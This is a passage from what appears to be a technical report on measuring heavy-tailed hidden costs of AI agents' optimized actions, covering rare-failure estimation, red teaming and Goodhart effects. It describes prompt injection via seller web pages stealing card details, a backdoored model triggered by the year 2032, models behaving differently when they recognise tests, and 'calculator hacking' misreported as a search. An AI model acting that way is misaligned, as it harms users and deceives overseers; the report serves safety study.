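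| Harm | Does the cap limit it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| A part never arrives | Yes, at $500 | |
| The agent places 1,000 bad orders overnight | Only at $500,000 | A daily spending limit |
| A seller steals the card details | No | A card number that works only once |
| The agent deletes the stock database | No | Read-only access and backups |
| Counterfeit pads cause a crash | No | Inspection before fitting |

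Most of these remedies limit the size of a loss, but inspection only makes a crash less likely, and no setting on the agent limits the loss if one happens.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, separates a business's own losses from its legal liability to others. The cap covers only some of the business's own losses, which also include damage to its data, operations and reputation. Xu and colleagues use public accounts of software failures to link data loss and spreading outages to an agent's permission to write, delete and deploy.

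Restricting an agent's permissions can limit some harms that a spending cap doesn't. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. The purchasing agent does all three, since it reads sellers' web pages, holds the company's card details and places orders. A thief could therefore use instructions on a web page to get the agent to send out the card details.

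The company could split the job between an agent and a simple program. The agent would read the web pages and propose an order, without access to the card. The program would then check that the seller was on an approved list and pay. This blocks the theft as long as the agent can pass on only a part number, a price and a seller from the list. It would not stop an approved seller from shipping counterfeit pads.

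Isolation works similarly. An agent that runs in a copy of the stock system, with no connection to the real one, cannot delete the real records. This protection ends when somebody copies the agent's changes into the real system without checking them.

A control that sometimes fails can make large losses rarer without limiting their size. Suppose the payment cap fails once in 10,000 orders, for reasons unrelated to the size of the loss. The chance of a direct loss above any level beyond $500 is then one ten-thousandth of what it would be without the cap, but ξ is unchanged, and a mean that was infinite without the cap is still infinite. To claim a true limit, the company needs a control that cannot fail in this way, or a second limit behind it, such as the balance of a separate account that the agent cannot refill.

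### Can red teaming find the limit?

Red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution", according to Trout and colleagues. They reason that testers can find the most sensitive data a system will leak or the most damaging instructions it will follow. They argue that a system has a shorter tail if it withstands sustained attacks without leaking customer data or making unauthorized payments.

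A successful attack, however, gives a lower bound on the worst case. If testers trick the agent into revealing the bank details of 200 suppliers, the worst case is at least that bad, and a more skilled attacker might obtain more.

An unsuccessful attack is evidence about how often the system fails. If each attempt has an independent probability p of causing a failure, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. After 300 attempts without a failure, the failure rate for such attempts is probably below 1%.

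This result doesn't show how much a failure would cost. At a failure rate of 1%, the expected loss per attempt is $10 if a failure costs $1,000, and $100,000 if it costs $10 million. The 300 attempts are equally compatible with both. More attempts without a failure would lower the upper limit on the rate, but the cost of a failure would still be unknown.

The limit on the rate also applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. Trout and colleagues warn that a refusal that holds on the first prompt often weakens by the tenth, and that testers must repeat their work because models and attack methods change from month to month. They also think the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

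Their claim is more defensible when the limit is part of the system's design and red teamers have tested it. For example, testers could try to get around the $500 cap by splitting an order, requesting a refund to a different account or paying in another currency. If they fail, the evidence that the cap holds is stronger. Likewise, the limit on a data leak comes from a list of the data the agent can reach, and testers can look for access that the list omits.

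### Measuring both tails

To find out whether hidden benefits offset hidden harms, the company has to measure both. It could choose 2,000 past orders at random and assess each one a year after it was placed, when worn parts and unreliable sellers have had time to become apparent. For each order it would record the signed gap between true value and proxy score, U* − U, which equals −C, so harms are negative and benefits are positive. The assessors should not know the proxy score when they estimate the true value, because a low price might influence their judgement.

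The distribution of the proxy score is not a substitute for that of the gap. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which score language models' answers during training, and found that one reward model's scores on text written by a language model roughly followed a normal distribution. They regard a light-tailed score as strong evidence that the error is light-tailed too. They note that the score can be light-tailed while the true value and the error are both heavy-tailed, but they expect this to be unusual in practice. For van parts it would be common, because prices vary within a narrow range while the full cost of a crash is part of both the hidden cost and the true value.

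The company should fit one generalized Pareto distribution to the largest harms and another to the largest benefits. A single fit to the absolute size of the gaps would mainly describe the heavier tail and could make the benefits look as extreme as the harms.

Suppose each fit uses the most extreme 5% of orders on its side, or 100 excesses. The estimated ξ is 0.6 for harms, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.9, and −0.3 for benefits, with a 95% interval of about −0.44 to −0.16. If the benefit threshold is $20 and β is $12, the estimated limit on benefits is $20 + $12/0.3 = $60. The company would have reasonable evidence that the harms have the heavier tail. The $60 limit would be much less certain, for the same reasons as the limit on lifespan.

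If both tails follow power laws, a small difference in ξ can determine whether harms or benefits are more common at large sizes. With ξ = 0.6 for harms and 0.4 for benefits, harms become about 6.8 times more common relative to benefits for each tenfold increase in size. Harms could therefore be as common as benefits at $100 but far more common at $100,000. Distinguishing 0.6 from 0.4 would require at least 430 excesses on each side, or about 8,700 audited orders.

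The company should also total harm and benefit separately within each order, because a quantilizer can upset the balance between them even when it looks convincing across ordinary orders. If an order saves a $300 repair and causes $300 of damage, its gap is zero, which hides both the benefit and the harm.

Large benefits are easier to miss than large harms. A crash leads to a police report and an insurance claim, but nobody reports a crash that was avoided. An audit can also miss rare benefits by chance. If one order in 10,000 brought a $1 million benefit, these orders would add $100 to the average value of an order, yet an audit of 2,000 orders would include none of them 82% of the time. As with red teaming, finding no large benefits puts a limit on how often they are likely to occur, but not on how large they could be.

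The best evidence for a cap on benefits would be a list of the ways an order can do good beyond what its price reflects. For an ordinary brake pad, the list is short. The pad may last longer than expected for its price or save a mechanic some time, and buying it may keep a useful supplier in business. The company can use the price of a replacement and the mechanic's wages to set maximums for the first two benefits. An audit can then check whether any observed benefit exceeds its maximum or has a cause missing from the list. The benefit of keeping a supplier in business is harder to limit, since that supplier might later be the only source of a vital part.

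This kind of cap also requires a fixed baseline. For example, a sound brake pad can appear to have saved a life if it is compared with a defective one the buyer might have bought instead.

Some purchases can prevent harm that would otherwise happen. A device that warns a sleepy driver might avert a crash that no brake pad would have caused or prevented. If the harm from crashes has no useful limit, the benefit of such a device has none either, and a clean audit cannot establish a limit. Even when the agent buys these devices, the company can still use the quantilizer bound on separately recorded harms if their average is finite.

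## Measuring rare failures in AI systems

The van company can run its purchasing agent thousands of times in a test environment before the agent spends any money. The company can then count the successful runs, which incident records leave out, and the results describe the current model rather than an older one. But most of these tests measure only how often a behaviour occurs. They help estimate the probability of failure in Srivastava's formula for expected loss, but reveal little about the severity of the harm.

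Direct testing also takes many runs when failures are rare. By the rule of 3/n from the previous section, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Researchers have developed several ways to study rare failures with fewer runs.

### Rare prompts and rare replies

A language model's replies are partly random, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply on one run and a harmful one on the next. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that the model shows a given behaviour in response. If the purchasing agent fails once in a million runs, every prompt might have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, or one prompt in a million might make the agent fail every time. The average failure rate is the same, but in the second case a dishonest seller who discovers the prompt can put it on a web page and cause the failure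 at will.

If the agent handles n prompts once each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. For a million prompts with an elicitation probability of 1 in a million each, this is 63%.

Many harmful requests seem to have a low but positive probability of eliciting a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them into complying. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

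An AI judge decided which replies were harmful, and its errors matter more as the number of samples grows. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 on average, it would flag at least one in a set of 10,000 safe replies 63% of the time. The figures for 10,000 samples could therefore be much too high even if the judge is very accurate on a single reply.

### Extending a line from the worst prompts

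Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger deployment. They call this highest value the worst-query risk. They first convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. However far we extend a line through the scores, it therefore always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of S, the fraction of prompts that score at least as high:

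log S = aψ + b.

To forecast the worst of n prompts, Jones and colleagues set S = 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back to a probability. Using a straight line means assuming that the scores have an exponential tail, with ξ = 0. Extreme value theory also allows other shapes, and they support this one mainly by analogy with how language models improve during training. This ξ describes the tail of the scores and is not necessarily related to the ξ of the harm.

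Suppose the company scores 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the eight in between lie on the line. From the tenth highest to the highest, S falls tenfold and −log p shrinks by a third. The forecast assumes that −log p will keep shrinking by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
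|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

The agent would probably not fail at all if the company ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once, but the forecast is that the worst of a million prompts would make it fail about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written prompts for each question. In the main tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling replies. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A forecast that fitted a lognormal distribution to −log p for all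 the test prompts was too low 72% of the time.

Some of the forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, or about 3,000-fold. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude in tests with 100 prompts to 1.3 in tests with 1,000. It was only 0.17 in a test on replies sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the probabilities were higher.

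The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, and the prompts in both came from the same source. A forecast for a billion real prompts would have to extrapolate much further, and users may also ask new kinds of questions.

### Why the forecast can be too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast's error into noise, curvature and the effect of missing kinds of input. The noise comes from fitting a line to only a few scores. It also tends to make the forecast too high, because the method assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest of 1,000 scores. On a logarithmic scale, the true share of prompts that reach that score is smaller on average. This may be why fewer than half of the forecasts in the main tests by Jones and colleagues were too low.

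Curvature can bias the forecast. If the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, the highest scores lie above the line and the forecast is too low, while a lighter tail makes the forecast too high.

The forecast can be too low if the test sample lacks a kind of input that appears in deployment. Suppose one in 100,000 seller pages contains hidden instructions to an AI agent. A test on 1,000 pages will almost certainly include none of these, so the fitted line describes only ordinary pages. A deployment on a million pages will include about ten, and their elicitation probabilities may be far above the line.

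This kind of failure also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, although the mock deployment was only eight times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts for each substance by giving one model the same instruction, which may have made them less varied than real prompts.

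Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large mock deployment, forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. Without a safeguard, this can make the model more dangerous. In one experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a prompt's risk score.

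They tested the remedy on a game in which the model must keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an especially strong attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a mock deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Retraining divided the squared error by about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk scores. In a navigation game with rare traps, it divided the squared error by 14, about the same as ordinary training to improve the agent's performance. On the toxic prompts, they used a version of retraining that changes the model as little as possible. It divided the squared error by 3.2, so the typical error shrank by a little less than half.

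A retrained model might also lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies and the retrained version in none.

However, the retrained models were evaluated only on the kinds of prompt used in training. If the company knows about hidden instructions on web pages, it can include them when it retrains the agent, but retraining offers less assurance about attacks nobody has thought of.

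### Making failures common and correcting for it

A different approach, importance sampling, estimates the probability of a rare failure by making it happen more often. Angell and colleagues draw replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more readily, and then reduce the weight of each harmful reply to correct for the alteration. With k replies x₁ to xₖ to one prompt, the estimated elicitation probability is

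(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model gives the reply x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average because the altered model gives each reply with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the formula and leaves the sum of p(x) over all harmful replies.

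Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so once in ten, with every harmful reply 1,000 times as likely as before. In 500 replies from the altered model, about 50 would be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies.

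In this example, each importance sample would replace about 1,000 direct samples if the weights were equal, but they vary, so the actual gain is smaller. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They compared against 10,000 direct samples per request, which is too few to check estimates much below 1 in 10,000.

The weights can themselves have a heavy tail. A reply's weight is the product of one ratio for each word or word fragment, so small differences between the two models can compound over a long reply. If the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original sometimes does, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low, but occasionally a sample will include it with an enormous weight. Averages of losses that follow a power law have the same problem.

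Importance sampling can estimate the probabilities of much rarer events if the altered model is well chosen. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. For events defined by whether particular word fragments appear in the output, it was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below 1 in 10 million, even with training included. But the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and checking for word fragments is much easier than checking whether an agent has harmed somebody.

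An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had an AI model write 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated elicitation probability was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the most dangerous paraphrase. The company would therefore need estimates for many wordings of each request.

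*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare prompts instead of rare replies. It estimates how often a random prompt makes a small model choose a particular output, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling here means searching for prompts that produce the output, then correcting the estimate for that search. It was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts.

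The search can fail completely if the dangerous prompts are well hidden. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that fails only when the cryptographic function SHA-256 maps its input to one particular value. Nobody can feasibly find such an input, but anyone who understands the model can calculate how rare the failure is. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and argues that examining a model's internals is more promising in such cases than only observing its behaviour.

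When a search finds no failures, the estimate is zero, which the company could easily mistake for proof of safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a way of scoring estimates that still works when some of them are zero. In its tests on small models, the best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized much more.

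### Approaching a rare failure in steps

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break one rare event into several more common ones. Their method, RARETRAP, starts with 1,000 random prompts and measures the severity of each reply. It keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe replies and varies them at random to build a new set of 1,000 prompts whose replies are all at least that severe. It then repeats the process until enough replies reach the target level. The probability of reaching the target is the product of the probabilities at each step:

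P(target) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × ⋯ × P(target, given the last level).

"Estimating the Tail of Hidden Costs from Strongly Optimized AI Actions" measures severity by how long or how repetitive a reply is, since both can waste a lot of computing power. In one run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tenth of the replies exceeded 878 tokens (words or word fragments), a tenth of those exceeded 1,719, and a tenth of those exceeded 8,118. About a third of the replies beyond that level reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The run took 3,700 replies, and direct sampling with the same number would have produced only about one that long.

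Reply length is a graded quantity, like the reward-model scores that Kwa and colleagues examined, so we can study the shape of its tail. In this run, the tail became heavier at greater lengths. A power law fitted to the first two levels gives about a 2 in a million chance of reaching 20,000 tokens, which is about 150 times too low. This may be because ordinary long replies eventually end, while a model that gets stuck keeps going until it hits a limit. A company that extrapolated from moderately long replies would have missed this, even with a careful fit.

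The probabilities depend heavily on how RARETRAP generates its prompts. It turns random numbers into 40-token strings using the vocabulary of a chosen language model. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated chance of an overlong reply was 55% with prompts based on the model's own vocabulary, but 0.9% with another model's. Across the tests, changing the source of the prompts changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare models on the same prompts, and do not present them as failure rates in actual use.

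Four estimates agreed well with direct sampling, but the comparison covered only probabilities high enough for direct sampling to measure. RARETRAP also needs a measure that increases gradually as the system approaches the failure. Deleting a database is all or nothing, so the company would have to find a graded warning sign, such as how many of the necessary permissions the agent has requested.

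*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to rare replies. The method uses signals from inside the model to regularly shift sampling effort toward partly written replies that seem more likely to end in failure. All replies come from the original model, so nobody has to build an unsafe version.

### Replaying real conversations

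These methods show how often a failure would occur in ordinary use only if the test prompts resemble what users ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, address this by using conversations with an earlier OpenAI model. They remove the earlier model's last reply, have the new model write a replacement, and use AI graders to count undesired behaviours. After the release, they check this forecast by applying the same graders to real conversations.

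OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models and reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of behaviour before looking at the real rates. The simulation forecasts were more accurate than ones based on deliberately difficult prompts, but overall no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 8.

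The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

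Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognize a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would appear safer than it is.

The simulation can't measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion real conversations. A larger simulation would help, but only with failures that past conversations can trigger. If the new model can make payments and the old one could not, old conversations may reveal little about how the new model handles money.

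Agents are also harder to test because their actions can have real effects. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to imitate the responses of files, websites and other tools. When this simulator had access to the relevant code and records of past responses, an AI judge could no longer reliably distinguish simulated runs from real ones. They tested this on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, for which they had detailed records. The van company would need similar records of its sellers' websites and its own purchasing system.

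### What each method can establish

The methods answer different questions, so the company can't simply pick the one that reaches the lowest probability.

| Method | What it estimates | How far researchers have checked it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | The highest elicitation probability among many prompts | Deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test | A score for each prompt, and test prompts of every important kind |
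| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The failure rate for one prompt | About 1 in 10,000 | Access to the model's internals, an unsafe version and a reliable judge |
| Importance sampling (Yang and colleagues) | The failure rate for one prompt | 1 in a billion, for simple events in small models | Access to the model's internals and extra training |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | How often severity reaches a given level | Only where direct sampling was possible | A graded measure of severity and 200 to 3,700 replies per estimate |
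| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | Failure rates in ordinary use | About 1 in 200,000 messages | Recent conversations, reliable graders and a realistic environment |

The company could start by replaying past orders to find the common failures, then use importance sampling on the kinds of order that worry it most. Extrapolation is safer to carry out because it doesn't require triggering any failures. Schwarzer and Niekum note that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous. For example, an agent altered to fail more often should not have access to the company's real bank account, even during a test.

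Even a good estimate of the failure rate leaves most of the uncertainty about large losses. Suppose tests show that the agent buys counterfeit brake pads in one order in 10,000, give or take a factor of ten, so the highest plausible rate is 100 times the lowest. In the section on loss records, the choice between borrowed values of ξ changed the estimated chance of a loss above $1 million by a factor of 360. More tests of the agent's orders would narrow only the range of failure rates.

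The company could try to measure the cost directly by using RARETRAP's stepwise approach, with severity measured in dollars. It would run the agent in a copy of the purchasing system, calculate the loss from each run, and concentrate on the runs with the largest losses. This could reveal sequences of orders that cost far more than any in the company's records. But the tail would partly reflect the severities the designers assumed, as with the losses Xu and colleagues calculated from agents' logs.

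## How optimization changes the hidden cost of the chosen action

Loss records, audits and most tests describe the base distribution, but an optimizer picks actions that are unusual in that distribution. The cheapest of 10,000 offers may be cheap because the seller is efficient or because the part is bad. The hidden cost of the chosen action therefore depends both on how large hidden costs usually are and on how they vary with the proxy score.

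### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three suppliers are equally good, and the company estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is $1,000. Each estimate is right on average. But the highest of three such errors averages about $850, so the supplier the company picks will be worth about $850 less than it expected, on average. With 100 equally good suppliers, the average disappointment is about $2,500. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in value, because the best one then tends to get the highest estimate despite the errors. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern when they corrected a mistake in their simulations.

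The usual remedy is to move each estimate toward the group average. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In this method, the data on all the suppliers help determine how far to move each estimate.

The same arithmetic applies to hidden costs. Since U = U* + C, the hidden cost C is the amount by which the score U overstates the true value U*. Suppose that among ordinary orders U* and C are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of $20 and $10. The hidden cost then accounts for a fifth of the variance of the score (100 out of 500) and, on average, a fifth of any increase in the score. An order that scores $50 above average has, on average, $10 more hidden cost and $40 more true value, so picking high scores is still worthwhile even though it raises the hidden cost.

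### Why the tail of the hidden cost matters

The split stays at one fifth only because both quantities follow normal distributions. Suppose half of the offers are good, each worth $10 more than the others, and the hidden cost is unrelated to whether an offer is good. The table shows the chance that an offer with a given score is good, for three distributions of the hidden cost, each with a mean of $10.

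| Score | Normal, standard deviation $10 | Exponential | Pareto, ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 62% | 73% | 89% |
| $50 | 97% | 73% | 66% |
| $100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

A good offer needs $10 less hidden cost than another offer to reach the same score. Under the normal distribution, a cost of $90 is thousands of times as likely as one of $100, so a score of $100 is strong evidence of a good offer. Under the exponential, the lower cost is 2.7 times as likely at every score. Under the Pareto, the two costs become almost equally likely as the score rises, so the chance that the offer is good falls back toward 50%, the share of good offers in the whole group.

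Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of this result, writing the score as true value plus error. They keep only actions that score above a threshold and let the threshold rise, much as a quantilizer does when q shrinks. If the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the selected actions returns to its level under the base distribution. The proof requires slightly more than a heavy tail, but power laws and the lognormal both meet the condition. If the error's tail instead falls faster than every exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. Exponential tails lie on the border between these cases, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that when the true value has an upper limit, errors with such tails make the average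 level off between the base average and the maximum.

Kwa and colleagues call the return to the base level "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The name can be misleading, because in the limit each extra dollar of score brings an extra dollar of hidden cost, so the company does as well as if it had picked orders at random. It can do worse than random only if the error and the true value are linked.

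### Why staying close to the base policy may not help

Developers who train language models on human feedback know that the score has errors. They usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, so training maximizes

average of U − β · D(P‖P₀),

where P is the new policy, P₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖P₀) is the average of log(P/P₀) over the new policy's actions. It is zero if the two policies are the same.

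This penalty constrains a policy only weakly when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the score under the base policy follows the Pareto distribution from the first section's table, with a mean of 1 and ξ = 0.5, so it exceeds 1,000 once in 4 million actions. A new policy that exceeds 1,000 once in 100 actions, and otherwise acts as before, raises the average score by about 20 with a divergence of only 0.1. A policy that exceeds 1 million once in 100,000 actions raises the average by the same amount with a divergence of about 0.0002. Rarer and more extreme scores can therefore make the average arbitrarily high with almost no penalty. Under an exponential distribution with the same mean, the same two changes each raise the average by about 10 and need a divergence of about 10.

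Kwa and colleagues proved this for any heavy-tailed score with a finite mean, and extended it to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. They also proved that if the true value has a light tail, its average approaches the base policy's average as the divergence shrinks to zero. Some policies therefore have an enormous score, a tiny divergence and no more true value than the base policy. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

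The theorems show that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, in which case the true value could grow too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence fixed. To raise its score without increasing the divergence, a policy can make its rare errors more extreme, but it must either make them rarer or let ordinary quality decline. Once the score is large, letting quality decline lowers the score much less than making the errors rarer does.

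Capping the score would remove the heavy tail but can create a new hidden cost. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with heavy-tailed profits. If its reward has a ceiling and a floor, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Useless and harmful optimization

The average true value can also fall on its way back to the base level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between the score and the true value among the top-scoring actions. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to zero, making further optimization useless, and strong if it becomes negative, making further optimization harmful.

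When the true value has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the correlation between the true value and the score is exactly zero beyond a certain score. With a power-law error, the true value first rises with the score and then falls back to the base level, and the correlation turns negative. If the true value and the error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If the true value does, the correlation approaches 1 and optimization keeps raising the true value.

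The negative correlation between true value and score among the selected orders comes from the same property that makes a mean-excess plot slope upward. Suppose the error has ξ = 1/3 and the company looks only at orders that score above $100. An order with a true value of $50 needs an error above $50 to qualify, and such errors exceed $50 by $25 on average, so its average score is $125. An order with no true value needs an error above $100, and such errors exceed $100 by $50 on average, so its average score is $150.

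A high correlation ρ between score and true value among all actions gives little protection. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more strictly than the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1). That limit is just under half of the actions for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is a rough guide. In one of their examples, where the true value also follows a power law, it gives a limit of about one action in 256, but the harm begins only at about one in 4 million.

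For lognormal errors they have only numerical results, in which the true value rises, falls and rises again. The theorem by Kwa and colleagues also covers this case and implies that the true value eventually returns to the base level.

### When the error depends on the true value

Most of these results assume that the error and the true value are independent, which is rarely realistic. For example, sellers often lower prices by using worse materials, so the same decision raises the score and lowers the true value.

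Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If U* and C are jointly normal, the share of each extra dollar of score that is true value approaches

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of U*, b is the variance of C and c is their covariance. With the standard deviations of $20 and $10 used above, the share is 80% when the two are independent, 71% when their correlation is 0.5 and 100% when it is −0.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the hidden cost, which keeps the share positive. If the standard deviations are the other way round and the correlation is −0.75, the share is −25%. Each extra dollar of saving then lowers the true value by 25 cents, although neither tail is heavy.

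A light-tailed error can also mislead if its spread depends on the action's true value. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for actions with a true value between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. It averages zero at every true value, but only mediocre actions can have large errors, so they get nearly all the extreme scores. However strict the selection, the average true value never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but it is 1, because actions near the top of the range need less error to reach a given score. Gui and colleagues proved that if normal errors vary most for the worst actions, strong selection eventually does worse than random choice.

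El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stricter. In this case, the error has the same mean and variance at every true value, but a heavier tail at lower true values.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which a lighter tail is worse. The true value cannot be negative, and large errors occur mainly when it is close to zero. If the error has tail index α, the average true value among scores above a high threshold m falls in proportion to m^(−α). Raising the threshold tenfold divides this average by 100 when α = 2, but by only about 32 when the tail is heavier, with α = 1.5. To predict the effect of optimization, the company therefore needs to know both the shape of the tail and how hidden costs relate to the score.

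### Tests on reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, each 1,024 tokens long, and 16,000 shorter sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the model-written text. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text had a heavy tail. One outlier suggested that they did, and the Hill estimate of ξ was about 0.2 at the highest scores but unstable below them.

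If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value should keep rising as optimization increases. But earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against reward models eventually lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the true value. Alternatively, the earlier reward models may have had heavier tails, or a better search might find extreme scores in the newer ones.

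Later work mostly agrees that the scores look light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments required adding heavy tails artificially.

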